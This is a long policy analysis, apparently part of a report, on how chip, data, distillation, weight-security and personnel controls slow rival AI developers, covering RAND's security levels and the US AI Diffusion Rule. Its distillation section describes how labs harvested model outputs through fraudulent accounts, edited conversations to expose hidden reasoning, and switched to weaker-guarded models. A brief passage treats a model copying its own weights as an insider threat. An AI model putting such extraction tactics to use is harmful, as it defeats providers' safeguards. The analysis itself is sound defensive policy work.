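where *L* now counts only people. If Claude could do 26% of the tasks entirely by itself, which is more than "led" means, and σ were 0.61, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times what the staff could do alone. The company's own account is consistent with that. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

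With α at 90%, the ceiling rises to more than 360 times. But it is still proportional to the number of people, so a lab at the ceiling that loses half its people loses half its output, however many chips it has. Automation could therefore strengthen a personnel control, if people still do some essential tasks and the control reaches those people. The control's effect would then depend less on restricting thousands of ordinary engineers and more on the departure of a few research leaders.

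It is hard to say how long humans will be needed for judgment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Users with more expertise also got more work out of each instruction. Few of these users were AI researchers, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a more direct test, which compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step takes some judgment, but it is a much smaller decision than choosing what to work on for a year.

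Tadepalli's forecast has the same weakness. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert would take to do it, and calculates that each doubling in the length of task AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Each doubling has recently taken a little over four months. But if a task is hard because it requires judgment, its length is a poor guide to its difficulty, and the last human tasks could remain human for much longer than the calculation implies.

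Outside checks have had limited success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A rival under chip controls gains less from using AI to do research than the leader does, because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. It depends on human researchers for longer, so restrictions on hiring would hurt it more. It also needs a model that can do research. If it steals the weights of one, it can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and visa rules and employment contracts can't prevent this.

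## Controls on data and on training from rival models

Governments have done less to control data than chips, model weights or personnel. A developer that is short of chips can get more out of them with better training data, and for many skills the best data available is the output of a stronger model. Training on that output, called distillation, is therefore the use of data that matters most to chip controls. Ordinary training data is much harder to control.

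### Public text and private records

Most of the text used to train frontier models comes from the public web. Anyone can collect it, and the nonprofit Common Crawl has been giving away copies of billions of web pages for years. If a government ordered websites to block foreign crawlers, those copies would still circulate. The government would also struggle to decide which data to protect, because nobody can reliably predict how much a given set of text will improve a model.

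Governments can do more about data that was never public. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies even if names have been removed, but only above set amounts, such as genomic data on more than 100 people, the precise location of more than 1,000 devices, or health records of more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell such data to buyers linked to those countries, and they must meet security requirements before giving access to a vendor, employee or investor with such links.

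The rule is mainly a defense against spying and blackmail. The executive order behind it also mentions that rivals could use the data to improve their AI, but training a general-purpose model doesn't require medical records, and the rule exempts information that is already public. The rule might slow work on a specialized model that predicts disease from genes, though China has many patients of its own whose data it could use.

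### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from its own training data, to keep a skill away from users rather than to slow a rival. This filtering matters most for open-weight models, because users can strip out safeguards that a developer adds later, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and compared the result with a version trained with that material included. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

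The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the removal had gained 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. One reason may be that the removal came late in training. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so any hacking knowledge already in the base probably remained. Exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on understanding code, a skill Moonshot was working hard to improve. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

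One developer's restraint doesn't stop others from releasing capable models, either. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so a criminal who finds K3.1 Pro a little too weak can download V4.1-Flash instead.

### How a strong model's answers become training data

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. The procedure is simple:

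1. The developer collects questions or tasks in the area it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or having a model grade the text.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

The last step is ordinary training on the teacher's answers. Token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), the student learns to predict each answer by reducing

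loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number *t* in the teacher's answer and *p* is the probability that the student gave it. The loss would be zero if the student had been certain of every token, and it grows the more the teacher's answer surprises the student.

Much of the computing power saved comes from not having to search for good answers. If a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 tries, it has to produce about 100 attempts for each success it can learn from. A teacher model that succeeds four times in five needs an average of 1.25 attempts, and they run on the teacher's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of computing power because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it again.

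The training itself can take very little computing power. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 21 million. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as many.

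That ratio also shows the limit of the method. Distillation improved Qwen at almost no cost, but only because Alibaba had already used the chips needed to build Qwen. A company without a capable model of its own has little to distill into. The student model also learns only what appears in the teacher model's answers, and only after the teacher is available. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo that the copies did not match the full capabilities of American models but sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

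A student model trained on a rival model's answers picks up the rival's skills but not its safety training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those answers contain little on either subject, because general reasoning carries over. This probably also made Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material less effective.

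Anthropic, which supports export controls, argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation strengthens the case for them, since distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. This is right about building the student model and about large training programs, but it is less convincing for small additions like the one in Shanghai, which would use very little of the computing power that any plausible chip limit would allow. Chip controls can do little to stop these small additions, and they make distillation more attractive.

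### Evidence from Chinese papers and American servers

The best evidence that distillation is common in China comes from Chinese sources. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. These describe how distillation began in academic experiments and is now mainstream in industry, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the training data. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

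Researchers who publish a method evidently don't consider it theft. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distill American models. Documents like these can't show how much of a leading model's ability came from the answers of American models.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its own servers. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its report of September 10, which runs to 154 pages, attributes further campaigns to seven labs:

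| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, without a count |
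| SenseTime | Not named | Named, without a count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

At its July pace, DeepSeek passed its entire February total about every four hours. Not all of these exchanges became training examples. During one ten-day stretch, Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already harvested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the user data this exposed. Anthropic competes with all of these labs, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it is also the only party that could have counted the traffic.

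Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

In April 2026 the US government, in a memo by Kratsios, also accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory and put the total distilled at billions of tokens. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million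 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped train only later versions, so the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1.

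At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the US government's view that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

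A sharper reply, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), appeared on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅). Its title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically stupid. The article argues that Anthropic used the phrase "distillation attack" to lump together three separate matters: breach of contract, fake accounts, and the forwarding of users' requests. It also complains that strong companies call training on other people's work fair learning, then object when others learn from theirs. It criticizes the Chinese founders for not seeing how a commercial dispute could become a matter of national security. It credits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with seeing this and forbidding distillation in its own work.

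Treating the three issues separately lets a government punish fraud without deciding whether it is wrong to train a model on another model's answers.

### Making answers harder to learn from

Contracts are the oldest barrier to training on a rival model's outputs. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Contracts do little to stop a customer who signs up under a false name, so companies look for unusual patterns of use, ask the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and ban those who can't.

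They also hold back the most useful part of the output. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from this trace than from the answer. Claude now gives users a summary of the trace. Anthropic compared the two by training student models on each, according to Xu (许) (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

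The protection those 8.6 points represent depends on the student's score before distillation. If that score was 65%, the summaries took away more than half of the student's gain, and if it was 40%, they took away about a fifth.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced tighter defenses against distillation. On its newest models, users with recently opened accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. Distillers had made such edits to expose the models' hidden reasoning. Classifiers (models that screen requests) block attempts to extract this reasoning, and Anthropic now charges for blocked requests and sets stricter limits on the accounts of users who keep trying. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

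Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that these methods have cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice, and the remaining data may still be enough for distillation. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, 300 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used.

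Developers who can't distill one model can also switch to another. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Moonshot, however, did extract a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3, according to NSA, CISA and FBI. This is the weakest-link problem again, since protection depends on the least careful American developer with a model worth copying.

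### Why companies run this layer

Governments can stop chips at a port, but they have no similar checkpoint for a model's answers. Only the company that runs the model, or a cloud service that resells it, sees the requests and can connect them to accounts and payments. The company or reseller also has to distinguish ordinary use from attempts to collect answers for training a rival model. A single request for help with data analysis looks the same in both cases, and the pattern appears only across thousands of requests.

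Officials also have little law to enforce. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion piece in a student magazine, points out that US law does not explicitly forbid distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before Congress, would have the Secretary of State identify foreign entities that extract model capabilities without authorization. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List.

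Hansen supports the bill but concedes that listed companies could open new accounts. The bill would probably mainly affect their other trade, since Anthropic already refuses to serve them, while a listing would also restrict what they buy from American suppliers of chips and other goods. The threat of being listed would matter most to a company with a lot of foreign business, such as Alibaba, and least to one that already can't buy what it wants. Lawfare called the White House's April memo "governmental fist-shaking", and Uren (2026) argued in July that America won't beat distillation, which has become a whole ecosystem.

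Leaving companies to block distillers themselves creates an incentive problem. Distillers pay for what they use, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of their traffic. A company that turns distillers away bears the whole cost, while all its American competitors share the benefit of slowing them down. The company gains little if the distillers move to a competitor's model, which is why Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defenses.

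These controls also affect legitimate users. Some developers have had to rewrite software that worked with Claude, and people who want to check how the model reached an answer see only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic puts its classifiers' false alarm rate below 0.1%, but on a service that handled a billion requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly block a million of them, and customers would pay for the blocked requests too. The federal agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

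## Protecting model weights and vetting the people who hold them

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation a developer gets by distilling a rival's model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the think tank RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At those prices, a thief could generate about 16 trillion tokens with GPT-4 before spending as much as OpenAI spent to train it. The thief also needs to know the network's structure, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

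Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. If one copy runs on 40 chips, a thief with 10,000 smuggled chips can run 250 copies, while a developer with a million chips can run 25,000. Those 250 copies are plenty for a team of hackers but too few to match the developer's research workforce. The thief also lacks the training data, the training code and the staff who know how to use them, so the stolen model soon falls behind the developer's next one.

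Chip controls and weight security therefore depend on each other. Suppose a leading lab finishes a new model every four months, and a rival manages to steal some of them at random. The rival uses its latest stolen model or its own best model, whichever is newer. Just after the lab finishes a model, the rival's average lag is:

| Share of thefts that succeed | Rival's own models are 9 months behind | Rival's own models are 18 months behind |
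|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 7.6 months | 13.6 months |
| 30% | 5.1 months | 7.4 months |
| All | 0 | 0 |

If tighter chip controls push the rival's own models from 9 to 18 months behind, the controls add nine months of delay when no thefts succeed, but only a little over two months when 30% of thefts succeed. Good chip controls also make weight security more valuable, because a successful theft then saves the rival more time.

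### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each including the defenses of the levels below it. Most later work on the subject uses these levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defenses it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
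| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software for using the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees |
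| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, supervision of everyone with access |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much bigger than text. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights out takes 23 days, but the same connection can carry about 250,000 tokens of answers every second. A thief could shorten this time by storing the weights at lower precision. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were very useful and caused little disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

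RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer missed 30% of attacks, the three levels would miss 9%, 0.8% and less than 0.01%. But an administrator who manages several layers could defeat all of them.

The top levels are educated guesses. Some of the experts thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

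### Where the labs stand

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed commitments. Its ASL-3 security standard, adopted in May 2025, protects weights against non-state attackers, partly by limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to authorize sensitive actions. That same month, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard. ASL-3 therefore seems to cover fewer insider threats than RAND's SL3.

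Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for every developer whose models can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It also recommends insider controls that bind even the chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise Anthropic might fall behind.

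In the meantime, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

In 2025, Nevo reviewed other labs' commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and found that they had promised less. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. But labs can do more than they promise, and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans, stricter vetting and limits on which employees could discuss sensitive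 projects.

Nevo, who also led the RAND study, gives two reasons why labs underinvest in security. A theft may do far more harm to the country than to the company, and a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that don't. Legislation could address both problems by requiring the same security of every lab. Anthropic has proposed a law that would include requirements for protecting weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

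### What the highest level would cost

A cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to make the highest security level available to labs by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The lab would keep weights in shielded enclosures on a network with no outside connection, and run only tested and approved code on the machines that use the weights.

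Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and require government help. The loss of research speed is harder to estimate. Under the draft, each enclosure must be in a single building, and large transfers between buildings must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

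*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a staff member at the safety organization Apollo Research, describes the daily burden that tighter security would place on researchers. They would have to wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools, see fewer results from other teams, and have less freedom to use the newest models in their work.

Even modest security improvements can take time from research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). This is a substantial delay because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company worked on security and alignment together, so we can't tell how much time each took.

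The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. That would leave the models most worth stealing with the least adequate protection.

### Insiders who leak

The best-documented theft by an AI insider involved plans for computers, not model weights. In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential material about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He pasted it into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, taking more than 2,000 pages in about a year. During that time he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work.

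Google did not uncover the uploads until December 2023. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. A background check at hiring would probably not have helped, because he joined Google in 2019 and started copying three years later. That is a reason to keep evaluating employees after they are hired, as nuclear reliability programs do.

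In at least two cases, model weights leaked through people outside the company that trained them, and the company could not get them back. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

In April 2026 a group gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, though not to its weights. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one member had access to Anthropic's systems through contract work, and that the group guessed Mythos's online location from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data. A lab that vets only its own employees leaves out the contractors, customers and cloud companies that can also let an attacker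 in.

Limiting access usually helps more than vetting. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would leak weights, and vetting catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. A lab with 3,000 employees would expect to have three leakers and catch two or three of them, while flagging about 150 innocent people. If the lab gave access to only 30 employees, it would expect 0.03 leakers among them before vetting anyone. The advantage is smaller if a foreign intelligence service targets those 30 for recruitment. RAND's experts disagreed over how far to limit access. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

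Access can also be temporary. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access must give a colleague a reason, and the colleague can approve it for a limited time. This stops a lone thief but relies on colleagues to refuse improper requests, which Ding's colleague did not do when asked to scan his badge.

The SL5 draft combines access limits with vetting. It assigns every job to one of five levels. All employees fill in a long background form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the top two levels also go through interviews. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the third level and above must report foreign contacts. Nobody may be alone in a room where protected systems operate.

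Private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can for a security clearance. They have no access to intelligence files, and US law forbids most of them to use lie detectors or to reject applicants because of their national origin. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. Nevo suggests exemptions from employment law, and the rules at nuclear plants offer a precedent.

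Vetting also doesn't work on AI agents, which now do much of the work inside labs. The SL5 draft treats a model that might copy its own weights out of the lab as an insider threat. Limits on access and outgoing data apply to agents as well as people.

### Experts who carry know-how

An engineer can remember how to train a better model, even though nobody can memorize terabytes of weights. Passing on this kind of knowledge may take only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's security levels to protect it. The main defense it proposes is compartmentalization, giving each person only the part of the method they need. Protection against the most capable states could also require isolated offices and restrictions on travel and remote work.

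Much know-how moves legally when employees change jobs. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google after 17 years and became a research leader at ByteDance in early 2025. California, where most leading US labs have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A lab there can sue over stolen secrets but cannot keep an expert from leaving. China, by contrast, restricts foreign travel by some of its AI staff.

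If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, US export law treats this as an export to that person's country, so the company may need a license before it shows a foreign engineer certain chip designs. This "deemed export" rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, people granted asylum, or published research. When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirements for advanced chips.

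The rule does little to control knowledge about training models, because most of it isn't on the control list. Even the rescinded January 2025 rule on model weights did not cover the skills of the people who trained the models.

Another rule, in force since October 2022, requires US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if they work abroad and no American product is involved. Support includes servicing machines and arranging deliveries. Within days, the Dutch machine maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and US toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. BIS later exempted people working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, although the companies themselves may still need licenses.

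The rule worked so quickly because chip factories depend on outside specialists to keep their machines running. It does not generally stop an American from joining a Chinese AI lab to train models. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, such work may need a license if the person knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Controls on people are therefore much tighter for making chips than for designing algorithms, although knowledge of algorithms is easier to use elsewhere.

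### Talent and safety research

Stricter vetting could cause the United States to lose some of the people it most wants to keep. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had their first degree from a Chinese university and 37% from an American one. Excluding Chinese citizens would mostly exclude people who intended to stay. A Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

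Suspicion can also drive experts to a rival country. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, of communist sympathies. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018. About two thirds of those who left went to China. Some may have had other reasons, since Chinese universities were also offering better pay and laboratories.

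Supporters of vetting reply that it need not depend on nationality or cover everyone. A lab could evaluate only the few dozen people with access to the weights, looking at their conduct, debts and undisclosed foreign ties. This argument is convincing for weights but less so for know-how, because hundreds of people may need to understand a training method. If a lab compartmentalizes that knowledge, researchers who value open discussion may leave, whatever their nationality.

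Secrecy could also make AI less safe. The Apollo Research essay points out that much safety research consists of testing the most capable model available in many ways, which requires wide access to it. Strict security might slow this research more than it slows efforts to make models more capable. The essay still calls the delay a "minimal price" for developing a technology that could cause extreme harm.

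As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people use a model through software that prevents them from copying the weights. This suits researchers who study a model's answers, but it works less well for those who study its inner workings, because they may need to export large amounts of data about the weights.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these defenses apply to open-weight models. As RAND notes, securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it.

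Open-weight models also limit how much delay the other controls can cause. If anyone can download a model that is six months behind the frontier, a rival whose own models are 18 months behind can cut its lag to six without stealing anything. Chip controls still limit how many copies the rival can run. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. They are mostly Chinese, so the companies that US controls are supposed to slow down are releasing models that reduce everyone else's lag. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

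People who want to restrict the release of model weights argue that a mistaken release is permanent, because nobody can recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. Gomes replies that closed models have a similar weakness if customers can train them further, and cites an experiment in which training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened its safeguards. But OpenAI can screen the examples and close the account, which nobody can do for a model on a private machine.

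Gomes also argues that restrictions would hurt countries that can't train their own models. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, so open-weight models are one of the few ways for poorer countries to adapt AI to their own languages and laws without depending on a foreign provider.

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, opposed a ban because criminals and foreign armies would ignore it. Anthropic's opposition is more credible because it sells closed models and would gain from a ban. Amodei proposed requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

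Tests would help only if every country with capable developers required them, including China. Otherwise a company could release a model in one country that another had blocked. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. Supporters of open weights expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this for biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

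A government can't undo past releases, but it can still protect models that labs haven't released. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to get a growing share of their best models' value from using them internally for research. If labs keep those models unreleased for longer, the gap between the best model a thief could steal and the best one anyone can download will grow, and weight security will matter more.

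## The United States: from one combined rule to separate controls

In January 2025, in the last days of President Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered chips, model weights and the people with access to both. BIS never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it removed most of the rule and introduced a narrower one on renting chips abroad, which left control of model weights to the companies that own them.

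### Country groups and caps

Earlier US rules tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and a few other countries. The Diffusion Rule also limited how many chips most other countries could accumulate, because a large enough cluster anywhere could train a frontier model, and Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It required a license for exports to every country, then treated three groups of countries differently:

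- **The United States and 18 allies**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a license, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.** The presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **Everyone else**, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland. These countries could import chips up to a cap.

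The rule set its caps in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a cap by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s:

| Allowance for the capped countries | TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer for one year, without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One country for 2025 to 2027, through ordinary licenses | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 days |
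| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 9 days |

The last column assumes that all the chips work on one model at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

Officials would normally approve licenses until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them. A government could as much as double its cap by giving the United States security assurances. A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user", an approved data center operator with a larger allowance of its own. BIS set these allowances to lag about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need.

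Approved companies based in the United States or an allied country had to limit how much of their computing power they moved elsewhere. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

The exemption for small buyers left a gap because it applied to each buyer separately, and BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's cap. Thirty buyers could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the cap allowed over three years. Each buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, but a smuggler could have set up 30 shell companies and signed a certificate for each.

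### Weights and the places that store them

The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights required a license. Officials would normally approve applications for allied countries and refuse them for all others. BIS was strict because a single leak could permanently give away all of a model's capabilities.

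The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal it. This exclusion would have applied to more closed models as open-weight models improved, and today the control would cover only the most recent closed models.

Developers also remained free to publish their model weights. An American company that couldn't send its weights to a bank in Brazil could have posted them online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

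The weights control also covered closed models above the threshold that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US controls. BIS reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

An American or allied company could store controlled weights in its own data centers in the capped countries without a license, but only if each site met three sets of conditions:

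1. **The site.** It had to meet the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services and pass an outside audit every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
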